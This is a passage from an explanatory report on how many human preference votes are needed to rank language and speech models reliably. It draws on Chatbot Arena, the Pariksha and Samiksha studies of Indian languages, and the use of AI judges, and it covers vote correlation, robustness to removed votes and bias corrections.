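All of these calculations share the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that votes are independent, and Lee shows that even a tiny correlation between votes can undermine them. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 90% power takes about 1,050 independent votes. If every vote had a correlation of just 0.001 with every other vote, no number of votes would be enough, because more votes average out individual quirks but not an error that all the voters share. Such a correlation is equivalent to a shared error of about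 1.6 percentage points, which might come from a display problem that affects everyone, for example.

Lee found almost no correlation of this kind on Chatbot Arena, but he tested only whether votes on the same prompt were alike, and nearly every prompt on that site was unique. The test would not have detected voters who consistently favoured the same style of answer. His result also gives little reason to expect low correlation in a study like Pariksha, which used the same 20 prompts repeatedly.

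Differences in taste cause another problem. Suppose 60% of users choose A 88% of the time, and the other 40% choose B 98% of the time. A wins about 54% of the votes. But in Elo points, the first group puts A about 350 ahead and the second puts B about 700 ahead, so B leads by about 70 on average. If each person votes once, adding voters only makes the 54% estimate more precise.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, conclude that to learn which model serves people better on average, a site has to ask the same person to compare the same two models on the same task several times. The number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the models get closer, but open sites rarely get any. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had fewer than three votes per user across all models and tasks. Single votes can show which model most people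 would choose, but even millions of them could give the wrong answer about which one serves people better on average.

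## At what sample size have real rankings settled?

Researchers can also estimate how many judgements a ranking needs by collecting far more than necessary, then ranking the systems again from smaller parts of the data. AI4Bharat and Josh Talks did this in 2026 for text-to-speech systems in Indian languages. About a tenth of their raters, or a fifth of their sentences, gave nearly the same order as the full set. Ranking chatbots on how well they answer questions probably takes more prompts than ranking systems on how well they read sentences aloud.

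### The speech study

AI4Bharat's *SpeechArenaBench*, the dataset behind *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, covers seven systems, including products from Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs. It uses the same ten languages as Pariksha, except that Urdu replaces Punjabi. Its 5,357 sentences come from 16 subject areas, such as news and conversation. Some are deliberately awkward, including tongue twisters, sentences full of numerals and formulas, and sentences that mix in English words.

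The 1,915 raters were native speakers from 22 Indian states. Before starting, they had to pass a listening test, explain some of their choices and complete training. In each comparison, a rater heard two unnamed systems read the same sentence and chose the first, the second, "both good" or "both bad". The software then locked that choice, so the rater couldn't change it to match later answers, and asked the rater to compare the clips on six qualities, such as pronunciation, expressiveness and background noise.

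The researchers collected more than 120,000 comparisons. Rankings based on either 100 to 200 raters or about 1,000 sentences were enough to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking.

The number of judgements is hard to work out from the number of raters. According to AI4Bharat, each rater evaluated 150 sentences, which would give about 287,000 comparisons for 1,915 raters. The published total is only about 63 per rater, perhaps because many people stopped early or the researchers discarded some of the work. The study doesn't report the judgement counts below, which are derived from the number of raters.

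| | 100 raters | 200 raters |
|---|---|---|
| At the assigned 150 judgements each | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| At the average of about 63 each | 6,300 | 12,500 |

The second row is probably closer to the truth, because it matches the data that AI4Bharat released. For seven systems, the idealised formula from the previous section gives a detectable gap of about 30 points with 6,300 clear votes and 14 points with 30,000. A ranking could therefore plausibly settle at these vote counts.

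The figures of 100 to 200 raters and 1,000 sentences almost certainly apply to all ten languages combined, since a single language had on average only about 190 raters and 540 sentences. If each language needed as many as the combined ranking did, ten separate rankings would take 1,000 to 2,000 raters and 10,000 sentences. The whole study had about that many raters but only about half the sentences.

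Chat rankings probably need more prompts than speech rankings because a chatbot's quality varies more from one prompt to the next. A speech system that reads one Marathi sentence clearly will usually read the next one clearly, but a chatbot can answer well about crop insurance and badly about inheritance law.

### What a correlation of 0.95 allows

The ranking needed fewer raters to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with seven systems than with five, even though the idealised formula gives a third fewer votes for five. This is mostly because of how rank correlation works.

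Spearman's rho, a common measure of rank correlation, compares each system's position in two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a system's two positions and *N* is the number of systems, then

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*N*(*N*² − 1))

When two neighbouring systems swap places, each moves by one position, so the sum of *d*² is 2. With seven systems, one such swap gives a rho of 1 − 12/336, or 0.96, which passes the 0.95 test. With five, it gives 1 − 12/120, or 0.90, which fails. If the researchers averaged rho over many random samples, an average of 0.95 would allow about 1.4 swaps per sample with seven systems but only 0.5 with five.

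A correlation of 0.95 is a poor target for comparing studies that rank different numbers of models. With 15 models, a ranking could contain as much error as 14 separate swaps of neighbouring models (a sum of *d*² of 28) and still reach 0.95. The measure also gives every swap of neighbours the same weight, wherever it occurs in the ranking. With seven systems, putting the second-best first gives the same 0.96 as confusing the two worst, although a company choosing a system would care only about the first mistake.

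Comparing a smaller sample with the full ranking also slightly overstates agreement, because the smaller sample is part of the full one. The effect is small for 100 raters out of 1,915, but a sample of 1,500 would agree with the full result almost automatically. Splitting the raters into two separate groups and comparing their rankings is a better way to check whether a ranking would hold in a new study.

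### How much is a repeated judgement worth?

The speech study counted raters and sentences separately because many votes from one person are weaker evidence than the same number from different people. A standard formula gives the size of this difference.

The effective sample size is the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information as the ones collected. If each person makes *c* judgements and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of *r*, then *n* judgements are worth

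*n* / (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0, people have no personal leanings and every judgement counts in full. When *r* is 1, each person always gives the same verdict, so only the number of people matters. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, traces the denominator of this formula to the statistician Kish, who used it for surveys.

Here is what 300 judgements on one pair of models are worth if *r* is 0.2:

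| People | Judgements each | Effective sample size | Margin of error for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ±5.7 percentage points |
| 100 | 3 | 214 | ±6.7 |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | ±14.8 |

Having the ten people judge more prompts would barely help. Even if each judged thousands, their votes would be equivalent to at most 10/0.2, or 50, independent judgements.

The formula works the same way for prompts. If one model misunderstands a question, everyone who judges that question will probably vote against that model, so their votes are not fully independent evidence.

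By this standard, the speech study was well designed. Seven systems form 21 pairs, so an average rater judged each pair about three times, and each pair got only about one judgement per sentence. With *r* at 0.2, repeated judgements by the same raters would reduce the roughly 5,700 judgements per pair to the equivalent of about 4,100. The loss would be larger if raters had strong feelings about a particular voice. An average rater heard each system in about 18 comparisons and could have marked down an irritating voice in all of them. With 18 judgements and the same *r*, the formula divides the sample by 4.4 instead of 1.4.

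### Does the usual bootstrap make intervals too narrow?

A bootstrap that redraws single votes gives too narrow an interval when the votes aren't independent. In the example with ten people, it would treat the 300 judgements as independent and give a margin of about ±5.7 percentage points, when the real margin is ±14.8. Collecting more votes from the same people would narrow the reported interval further but hardly change the real one.

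*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about groups of related test questions and recommends clustered standard errors. These use the measured similarity of results within each group, so nobody has to guess *r*. A group counts as one observation if its results are identical, and the calculation gives the ordinary standard error if results within groups are unrelated.

The equivalent change to the bootstrap is to redraw whole groups, as the software in *evalci* (2026) does. For a preference ranking, this means drawing raters at random and keeping all of each rater's judgements together, or drawing prompts at random and keeping all the judgements on each prompt together. A study that reuses both raters and prompts should allow for both, because redrawing raters doesn't account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts.

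On an open site, the voters matter more than the prompts, since most prompts get one vote. The correction may be small. With three votes per person and an *r* of 0.2, intervals should be about 18% wider. But even when the average is three, a few people may vote a hundred times, and they have far more influence than the average indicates.

Redrawing groups also works badly when there are few of them. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8–12%. Reanalysis therefore can't fully correct the intervals from a study with 20 prompts.

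AI4Bharat's released data includes an anonymous rater code and the sentence text for every comparison, so anyone can calculate the intervals by vote, by rater and by sentence. Comparing them would give a measured *r* for Indian raters to replace the 0.2 assumed here.

### How precise was Pariksha?

Pariksha compared each pair of models 20 times in each language, not counting repeats with the answers swapped. The previous section gave the variance of the gap between two similar models as 8/(*mN*), for *m* votes per pair and *N* models. In Telugu, with 15 models, this is 8/300, so the standard error is 0.163, or about 28 Elo points, and the 95% margin is about ±56 points.

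| Language | Models | Margin for the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 20 | ±48 points |
| Telugu, Bengali | 15 | ±56 |
| Marathi | 12 | ±62 |

These figures treat the majority verdict of the three judges as one vote. They also assume that all the comparisons are independent, which is too optimistic, because each model gave one answer per prompt and the study reused that answer in many comparisons. In Telugu, it compared each answer with those of 14 other models. If a model misread a question about fixed deposits, that one mistake probably lost it most of the 14 comparisons.

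We can put an upper limit on how much this widens the margin. Suppose judges always agreed on a complete ranking of the 15 answers to a prompt, and that this ranking was random from one prompt to the next. If A's answer beat C's, the chance that it also beat D's would rise from a half to two-thirds, which is a correlation of 1/3. With 14 comparisons per answer, the formula gives 1 + 13/3, or about 5.3. The margin would then be ±56 multiplied by the square root of 5.3, or about ±128 points.

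The true figure is somewhere between these two, since judges don't agree perfectly. Watts and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.54 overall, 0.50 on the cultural prompts and 0.57 on health and finance. Judges agreed often enough that the repeated answers must have added uncertainty, so ±56 is certainly too small.

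Pariksha's largest gaps between models exceed even the wider margin. In Kannada, for example, AryaBhatta-GemmaOrca's 439-point lead over Gemma 7B is more than three times the margin. But they ranked second and twelfth, so neighbouring models in that range were only about 44 points apart on average. Pariksha could show which models were near the top or bottom in Kannada, but most of the exact places in the middle could have changed with another set of 20 questions.

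### Three judges on one prompt, or one judge on each of three?

An organiser who can pay for three judgements on a pair of models can ask three people to compare the same two answers, as Pariksha did, or use three prompts and ask one person to compare the two answers to each.

If we use the kappa of 0.54 as a rough value for *r*, three judgements on the same prompt are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.54), or about 1.4 independent ones. Three judgements by different people on different prompts are worth about three, so they give roughly twice as much information.

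That comparison slightly understates the value of the first design. Some of the agreement in Pariksha came from comparisons between a very good model and a very bad one, where any three people would agree on any prompt, so the correlation due to the particular prompt must be lower than 0.54. If it were 0.2, three judgements on one prompt would count as much as 2.1 on separate prompts. Separate prompts would still be better, but by less.

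New prompts also cost money. At the rates in Samiksha's healthcare pilot (Rs 10 per question and Rs 20 per evaluation), one prompt with three judgements costs Rs 70, and three prompts with one judgement each cost Rs 90. Per independent judgement, the first design costs about Rs 49 and the second Rs 30 when *r* is 0.54, but Rs 33 and Rs 30 when *r* is 0.2. The gap widens again if the organiser uses each new prompt for several pairs of models, which spreads the cost of writing it.

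Watts and colleagues planned to use more prompts and fewer comparisons on each. This could help a study like the Telugu part of Pariksha, which used 2,310 comparisons with three judges each, or 6,930 judgements. For the same number of judgements, an organiser could write 990 prompts, split 14 of the 15 models into seven pairs for each prompt, and ask one person to judge each pair. No two people would then judge the same answer.

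Every pair of models would then have 66 judgements, and the margin would be about ±31 points. Majority voting exaggerates gaps by up to half, so Pariksha's ±56 could be equivalent to ±37 on this scale, before any allowance for repeated answers. The 970 extra prompts would cost Rs 9,700 at Rs 10 each, compared with Rs 69,300 for the judging. The models would have to generate nearly 14,000 answers instead of 300, which is cheap for most of them.

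Some repetition is still useful, because without it organisers can't measure how often judges agree or notice someone who clicks at random. Repeating a tenth of the comparisons would probably be enough for that. Samiksha had two people judge every comparison. With *r* at 0.54, the second judge added only about 30% to the information from the first, but this mattered much less than in Pariksha because Samiksha had thousands of prompts per language.

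### Removing two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can be stable in all these ways and still depend on a few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first. The first version, from September 2025, reported that removing 0.02% of the votes could be enough. The lowest figure in the revised version is 0.003%, or two of 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena.

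According to *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, there are more than 10 to the power of 194 ways to remove 57 votes from that dataset, so Huang and colleagues couldn't try them all. Instead, they estimated how much removing each vote on its own would change the gap between two models. They then removed the votes that, by this estimate, did most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculated the whole ranking to check whether the order had changed.

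Because of that last step, every change they report is real. But the search can miss votes that matter only in combination, so a ranking may still be fragile even when the search finds nothing.

They applied the method to several sites run by the Chatbot Arena team, to two sports, and to MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions whose judges were mostly graduate students. For some datasets, they also used ranks based on confidence intervals, which let several models share first place. The last column shows how many removals changed the group of models in first place.

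| Data | Total votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share | Removals, with interval-based ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | – |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena (websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | – |
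| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

Search Arena needed fewer removals under the interval-based method because another model can tie for first place more easily than it can overtake the leader. Lower places on Chatbot Arena were just as fragile, since removing three votes changed the top five and removing one changed the top ten.

Both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes were surprise defeats for a version of GPT-4. One user asked how to make a Python package that people could install, and preferred the answer of Vicuna-13b, a much weaker model. Another wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV and preferred a model in 45th place. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which thought GPT-4's were clearly better both times. (Their paper contradicts itself about which of two GPT-4 versions was originally first, but removing a model's defeats can only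 help it, so the one that lost must have been second.)

Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on a Bradley-Terry score because the method sets scores so that each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. If GPT-4 had a 95% chance of beating Vicuna, losing left it 0.95 wins below expectation, while a loss to an equally strong model would have left it only 0.5 below. Broderick, one of the researchers, told MIT News that such voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or been unsure.

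### Why valid confidence intervals don't prevent this

The Chatbot Arena result is less alarming than it sounds. If removing two votes can reverse the order of two models, the models are practically tied, and any reasonable confidence interval would show that. The share of votes removed also looks tiny partly because the total includes votes on dozens of other models. Every vote that Huang and colleagues had to remove involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

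WebDev Arena is a better test of the intervals, because its leader was alone in first place even when ranks were based on them. Removing the 160 votes that helped the leader most, 1.5% of the total, ended its sole lead. The intervals were still valid, because they measure how much the result would vary if the site drew another random set of votes, and a random set would almost never be missing exactly those 160.

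Suppose model A beats model B by 5,100 votes to 4,900, a lead of about seven Elo points. The 95% confidence interval for A's win rate is 50.02% to 51.98%, so the lead is barely statistically significant. Removing 201 of A's wins would put B ahead, whereas removing 201 votes at random would take about half from each side and leave A with nearly all of its lead.

If A again wins 51% of the votes, but out of a million, the interval shrinks to 50.9% to 51.1%, and A would almost certainly win another round of voting among the same kind of people. But removing 20,001 of A's wins, again 2% of the votes, would still put B ahead. More votes reduce random error, but they don't make A's lead a larger share of the votes.

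Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proved a version of this for many statistical methods, including the kind used to fit Bradley-Terry scores. The sensitivity depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation between individual observations. It persists in large samples and can occur even when the statistical model is exactly right. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits.

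Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. The leader never changed except on Chatbot Arena, where it stayed first 77 times. Ordinary gaps in the data, such as a server losing a few hundred votes, are therefore unlikely to matter much for most of these rankings.

The worst case matters when the people whose votes decide the ranking differ from the people who read it. If A's 2% lead comes entirely from students asking about code, a hospital has little reason to prefer A, even if the interval is narrow. The worst case also matters if someone is trying to influence the result, which a later section covers.

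Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. That may be part of it, but MT-bench also had only six models, and its leader, GPT-4, may have been further ahead. Their experiment supports this second explanation. When they deleted the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required removing 38 judgements instead of two, with the same voters and the same sort of prompts. When they deleted the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63.

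When a study has few prompts, removing single votes is too weak a test of its ranking. In the Telugu part of Pariksha, one prompt accounts for 5% of the comparisons. If model A's answer to that prompt beat all 14 others and model B's answer lost to all 14, the prompt would add about 32 points to A's lead over B. Recalculating the ranking without each prompt in turn would show which leads depend on a single prompt, and would take only 20 recalculations per language.

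## Can fewer human judgements be enough?

Organisers can manage with fewer human judgements by choosing comparisons carefully, borrowing evidence from other languages, or using an AI judge (a language model that gives the verdict in place of a person). Most reported reductions are between 5% and 35%. Larger ones are possible, but they depend on assumptions that can easily fail in a language with few votes.

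### Spending votes on uncertain pairs

Chatbot Arena's sampling rule favours pairs of models for which one more vote would most improve the estimated win rate. To test the rule, LMSYS fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and used those scores to simulate new votes. The rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a chosen precision, while picking pairs at random needed 6,800. But to estimate the scores, which decide the ranking, the rule needed 16,400 votes, only 5% fewer than the 17,200 needed with random pairs.

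One likely reason is that the rule still spreads votes quite evenly. If *s* in the formula is the standard deviation of a single vote, a pair that one model wins 90% of the time eventually gets about 82% as many votes as an evenly matched pair.

Concentrating votes even more on close pairs doesn't necessarily help, because it gives up the indirect evidence from other pairs. Suppose 15 models of similar strength are ranked with 10 points between neighbours, and the organisers collect votes only on the 14 neighbouring pairs. Each pair needs about 9,500 votes, or 133,000 in total, the same as if the votes were split equally among all pairs.

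Adaptive pairing saves much more when the models are far apart and the organisers have a narrower question. Suppose 15 models are spaced 50 points apart and a hospital wants only the best one. Separating the top two takes about 10,600 votes if the votes are spread evenly over all pairs. The organisers could instead spread 2,600 votes evenly and pick the five leading models, which would almost certainly include the true top two. They would then need about 1,500 more votes among those five, for a total of about 4,100.

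Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, tested a rule of this kind on ten models with 10,000 simulated votes. Nine times out of ten, the rule chose a pair that included a model still in contention for first place. The votes were enough to establish the best model in 52% of trials, compared with 38% when every pair was equally likely to be chosen.

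The limit from ranking theory still applies. If the top two models are 10 points apart, finding out which is better takes about 9,500 direct votes between them, even if the organisers know from the start which two models to compare.

Sampling this unevenly also requires reweighting the votes. In another test, Sargent and colleagues mostly compared the five current leaders with one another. Without reweighting, the 90% confidence interval for at least one gap contained the true value in only 40% of trials. Reweighting raised this to 88%.

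Organisers should also decide in advance how many votes to collect. If they check the ranking every few hundred votes and stop as soon as a leader emerges, the lead is more likely to be due to chance. Sargent and colleagues' guarantees assume a fixed stopping point, though the researchers cite newer methods that allow repeated checks.

### Choosing prompts that separate the models

Some prompts make the difference between two models much easier to detect than others. LMSYS took 30 prompts on each of several topics and had an AI judge compare GPT-4's answers with those of Llama-2-70b, a weaker model. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 73% on database queries and 53% on film recommendations. These win rates are rough because each comes from only 30 prompts, but if they were exact, detecting the difference would take about 36 votes with database queries and about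 1,800 with film recommendations.

Using more programming prompts to reduce the number of judgements needed changes what the ranking measures. Suppose model A wins 70% of its comparisons with model B on programming and 45% on family problems. If a tenth of users' questions are about programming and the rest are about family problems, A wins 47.5% overall and should rank below B. But if the organisers make 80% of the prompts about programming because those prompts separate the models well, A wins 65% and ranks first.

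Organisers can correct for this by weighting each topic by its real share of users' questions when they calculate the scores. They then need enough votes on family problems too, so they save fewer votes overall. A safer way to save votes is to skip comparisons where the two answers are practically identical and record them as ties.

### Borrowing votes from other languages

A model that writes good Hindi and Marathi probably writes decent Gujarati as well. Instead of ranking the models in each language from scratch, organisers can give each model a shared score for all languages plus a deviation for each one:

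score in a language = shared score + deviation for that language

The method assumes that most deviations are small. It then pulls each language's result towards the shared one, and pulls hardest where there are few votes. The weight on the language's own votes is

*t*² / (*t*² + *e*²)

where *t* is the typical size of the real differences between languages and *e* is the standard error of the language's own result.

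Suppose A leads B by 40 points across all languages, and this lead typically varies by 30 points from one language to another. In Assamese, 440 votes on 14 models put B ahead by 60 points, with a standard error of about 60. The Assamese votes get a weight of 900/(900 + 3,600), or 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.2 × (−60) + 0.8 × 40 = 20 points in A's favour.

If Assamese is a typical language, this is a large improvement, because the standard error falls from 60 to 27 points, as it would with five times as many votes. But if Assamese speakers prefer B by 60 points, the ranking puts the wrong model first. The 95% interval, from B ahead by 33 to A ahead by 73, excludes the true difference. With about 7,000 Assamese votes, their weight would rise to 0.8 and the estimate would put B ahead by 40.

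Pooling votes across languages hides differences when a language has unusual results and few votes. The two often occur together, because developers tend to have less training text in small languages. Bhat and colleagues report that AI judges in Samiksha gave Aya-expanse-32B low scores in nine of the eleven languages, but 2.71 out of 3 in Hindi and 2.76 in Indian English, the two it supports. If most of the votes came from Hindi and English speakers, pooling would make Aya look much better in Assamese than it is.

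Organisers could avoid that mistake by checking which languages each model supports, but other cases have no such warning sign. For example, pooling would probably treat much of GPT-5's lead over Gemma in Kannada as noise, which may or may not be correct. If organisers published the pooled estimate beside one based only on votes in that language, readers could see when the two differ.

### GPT-4 as a judge in Pariksha

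AI judges are attractive because researchers can collect a million judgements from them without recruiting anyone. Watts and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do the same comparisons and standalone ratings as Pariksha's human judges, with similar instructions. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the human and GPT-4 rankings agreed. If no models are tied, a tau of 0.76 means that the two rankings put 88% of pairs of models in the same order, and a tau of 0 means that they agree on half.

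| Language | Tau for comparisons | Tau for standalone ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Gujarati | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Marathi | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Telugu | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Bengali | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Agreement was usually lower for the standalone ratings, though not in Telugu, and Bengali was lowest on both measures. In Marathi, GPT-4 often disagreed with people about individual comparisons but still produced a similar ranking, so most of those disagreements must have cancelled out.

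The averages are good partly because Pariksha included models that could barely write some of the languages, and any competent judge would put them below GPT-4o. Agreement on individual verdicts was lower for cultural prompts than for health and finance prompts.

GPT-4 was worse than people at noticing when both answers were bad. In comparisons where human raters had found made-up facts in both answers, GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. It also missed grammatical mistakes and gave higher scores than people did when scoring answers one at a time.

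When GPT-4 replaced the human judges, its own average rank improved by 1.4 places, more than that of any of the other ten models in the check. Bias towards its own answers is a plausible explanation, but GPT-4 also ranked Google's Gemma 7B higher than people did, so it may rank certain styles of writing higher, including its own.

### Four judges that agreed with each other

For Samiksha, Bhat and colleagues used four models as judges: Qwen3-235B-Instruct, Kimi-K2, Gemma-3-27B and Sarvam-M. They chose models they could run on their own computers, which made 1.3 million verdicts affordable. The overall tau between the AI and human rankings was only 0.27, meaning they put about 64% of pairs in the same order. Part of the drop from Pariksha's 0.76 is probably because Samiksha's researchers had removed the worst of the models being ranked before people started judging.

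The AI judges ranked GPT-5 first in both standalone ratings and comparisons. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox", because people ranked it last in the standalone ratings. But people ranked it second in the comparisons, so the AI judges were close to one of the two human rankings. The size of the gaps between models is clearer evidence of a problem with the AI judges. They put GPT-5 about 1,540 points ahead of Aya, which implies that GPT-5 would win more than 99.9% of comparisons with Aya, whereas the human win rates suggest that the best and worst models were only about 250 points apart.

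The four language-model judges agreed on 92% of comparisons. If this is the rate at which any two of them agreed, and if their mistakes were independent, each would have to be right about 96% of the time. But language models train on much of the same text and may share the same biases. If all four choose a long, formal answer over a short one that a Kannada speaker finds more useful, they will agree and all be wrong. Adding a fifth judge with the same bias would only make the result look more certain. The only useful test is to compare the judges' choices with people's.

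On standalone ratings, the judges gave exactly the same score only 45% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had warned that changing the judge was likely to affect such scores more than comparisons.

Of the four, the Qwen judge was closest to people, matching their top three in nine of the 11 languages. But people put four Qwen models in their top five, which weakens this evidence because a judge that merely favoured its own family would also have agreed with them.

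### Showing the judge some human ratings

Bhat and colleagues tried to improve two of the judges, Sarvam-M and Qwen, by including human-rated answers in their instructions. These examples came from the same language and subject as the answer under evaluation, and the two human raters had agreed completely on each one. They included an example for each available rating to show what people considered a poor answer as well as a good one.

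The Sarvam-M judge's tau rose by 80%. For 14 models, the published significance levels are consistent with a rise from about 0.27 to 0.49, which would mean that the judge ordered 68 of the 91 model pairs as people did, up from 58. The Qwen judge, whose ranking was already closer to the human one, improved less. With the Sarvam-M judge, GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth, still far above its last place in the human ranking.

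The improvement is limited evidence because the researchers tried this only on the standalone ratings. If the human comparisons are the better guide to GPT-5, ranking it lower made the judge worse. The researchers also took the examples from the same collection of ratings they used to check the result. Testing the judge on new models with new raters would show whether it had learned what Indian users want or only how the original raters fill in the form.

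### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

Another approach is to accept that the AI judge is biased and measure the bias. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, have an AI judge every comparison and people judge a random sample of them. The corrected win rate is

*h* − *k* × (*a* − *b*)

where *h* is the win rate according to people, *a* is the AI judge's win rate on the same sample, *b* is its win rate on all the comparisons, and *k* depends on how closely the AI and human verdicts move together.

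Suppose people judge 500 of 20,000 comparisons and prefer model A in 54% of them. The AI judge picks A in 65% of those 500 but only 62% of all 20,000, so the sample is slightly more favourable to A than the full set. If *k* is 0.5, the corrected win rate is 54 − 0.5 × 3, or 52.5%. The AI judge rates A about ten points higher than people do, but this bias cancels out because it affects both of the AI judge's percentages equally.

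The share of human votes saved equals the square of the correlation between the AI's verdicts and people's. Detecting a 50-point gap between two models normally takes about 380 votes:

| Correlation with people | Human votes saved | Human votes still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 380 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 346 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 285 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 194 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 72 |

In their experiments, ready-made judges reduced the number of human votes needed by at most 12.2%, and judges trained on earlier human votes reduced it by at most 24.8%, so the correlations were at most about 0.35 and 0.50. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) found similar gains on 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Adding AI verdicts increased the effective sample size by 20–35%, depending on the judge, which is equivalent to needing about 17–26% fewer human votes.

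In Pariksha, Watts and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between GPT-4 and the human majority in Indian languages. Kappa is close to a correlation when GPT-4 and the humans choose each option at similar rates. It was 0.49 for comparisons and 0.31 for standalone ratings. These values suggest that using GPT-4 could reduce the number of human judgements needed by roughly 24% for comparisons and 10% for ratings. Samiksha's 0.27 can't be used this way because it compares whole rankings instead of individual verdicts.

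Even an ideal AI judge could not remove the need for human judgements, because people disagree with each other. Suppose two people agree on 80% of comparisons, about the rate for two experts in one of LMSYS's checks. Suppose also that the models are equally popular overall and that every comparison splits people in the same proportion. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would then match one person's vote about 89% of the time. Its picks would have a correlation of about 0.77 with that person's votes, which would reduce the number of human judgements needed by 60%.

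The correction can also use the judge's error rates directly, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes. For example, an AI judge might pick answer A in 80% of the comparisons where people prefer A, and in 30% of those where people prefer B. If it picks A in half of all comparisons, people must prefer A in only 40% of them. The paper's method also allows error rates to differ between groups of answers. Rankings for Indian languages would need this, since a judge that is reliable in Hindi may be much less reliable in Bengali.

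Sargent and colleagues combine this kind of correction with adaptive pairing. In their test with ten models, adding AI verdicts raised the share of trials that established the best model from 52% to 74%. However, a program simulated the voters by scoring each answer and choosing the one with the higher score, except when the two scores were close. Real people are less consistent, so an AI judge would probably predict their choices less well.

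In a separate simulation, they used the AI verdicts to run expensive models less often while keeping the ranking equally precise. This cut the cost of running the models by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and almost nothing with a useless one. When they relied on the AI judge alone, at least one of the 90% intervals never contained the true gap. They also prove that a site loses precision if it stops collecting human votes on a pair, unless the judge predicts every vote perfectly.

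### Ranking a new model before anyone has voted on it

Developers release models faster than most sites can collect votes on them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, 2026) use only AI verdicts on a new model to estimate where people would rank it. They first use human and AI verdicts on older models to learn how strongly each AI judge responds to differences that people care about, and how much features such as length and formatting affect its verdicts. They then apply the same corrections to the new model.

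They tested this on 20 Chatbot Arena models, using 23,284 human votes and verdicts from ten AI judges. They treated each model in turn as new, and their method estimated its score more accurately than the other methods they tried. In simulations, their method placed a new model in exactly the right position 41% of the time when neighbouring models were about 17 points apart, and 85% when the gap was about 70 points.

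More AI verdicts help only up to a point. With 1,000 human votes, increasing AI verdicts from 1,000 to 16,000 greatly reduced the uncertainty from the AI judges but barely changed the uncertainty from the human votes. An organiser with 1,000 votes in Assamese therefore can't get a precise ranking just by adding AI verdicts.

The method also assumes that, after correction for measured features, the AI judges treat a new model like the older ones. This assumption could fail for GPT-5. If the AI judges in Samiksha liked something about its answers that people didn't, and no older model's answers shared it, the correction would have missed it and left GPT-5 ranked too high. A few hundred human votes on each new model in each language would help catch the largest of these errors.

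## Whose preferences are counted, and what sways them?

Collecting more votes makes a ranking less sensitive to voters who misclick or lose interest, because their mistakes favour no model in particular. It doesn't correct for a habit that some voters share, such as choosing whichever answer looks more thorough, because their votes all push the ranking the same way.

Suppose model A writes short answers, model B writes long ones, and careful readers prefer A 54% of the time. If a fifth of voters click at random, A wins 53.2% of the votes. If a fifth always choose the longer answer instead, A wins 43.2%.

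| Votes | A's share if a fifth click at random | A's share if a fifth choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% ± 9.8 | 43.2% ± 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 53.2% ± 3.1 | 43.2% ± 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 53.2% ± 1.0 | 43.2% ± 1.0 |

In either case, 100 votes would be too few to rank A and B reliably. With 10,000 votes, A still has a clear lead despite random clicking, but the shared habit gives B an equally clear lead.

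This example assumes that the careful readers are right. If long answers are more useful to a fifth of the voters, their preference is a difference in taste rather than a bias, and the ranking should count it. Vote totals alone aren't enough to tell taste from bias.

### How far do judges agree?

In Pariksha's comparisons, Watts and colleagues found that judges agreed with each other about 70% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who choose at random from three options will match about a third of the time. Fleiss' kappa removes the luck:

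kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 70% and chance agreement of about 35% give (0.70 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) = 0.54, the published value. The judges therefore achieved slightly more than half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

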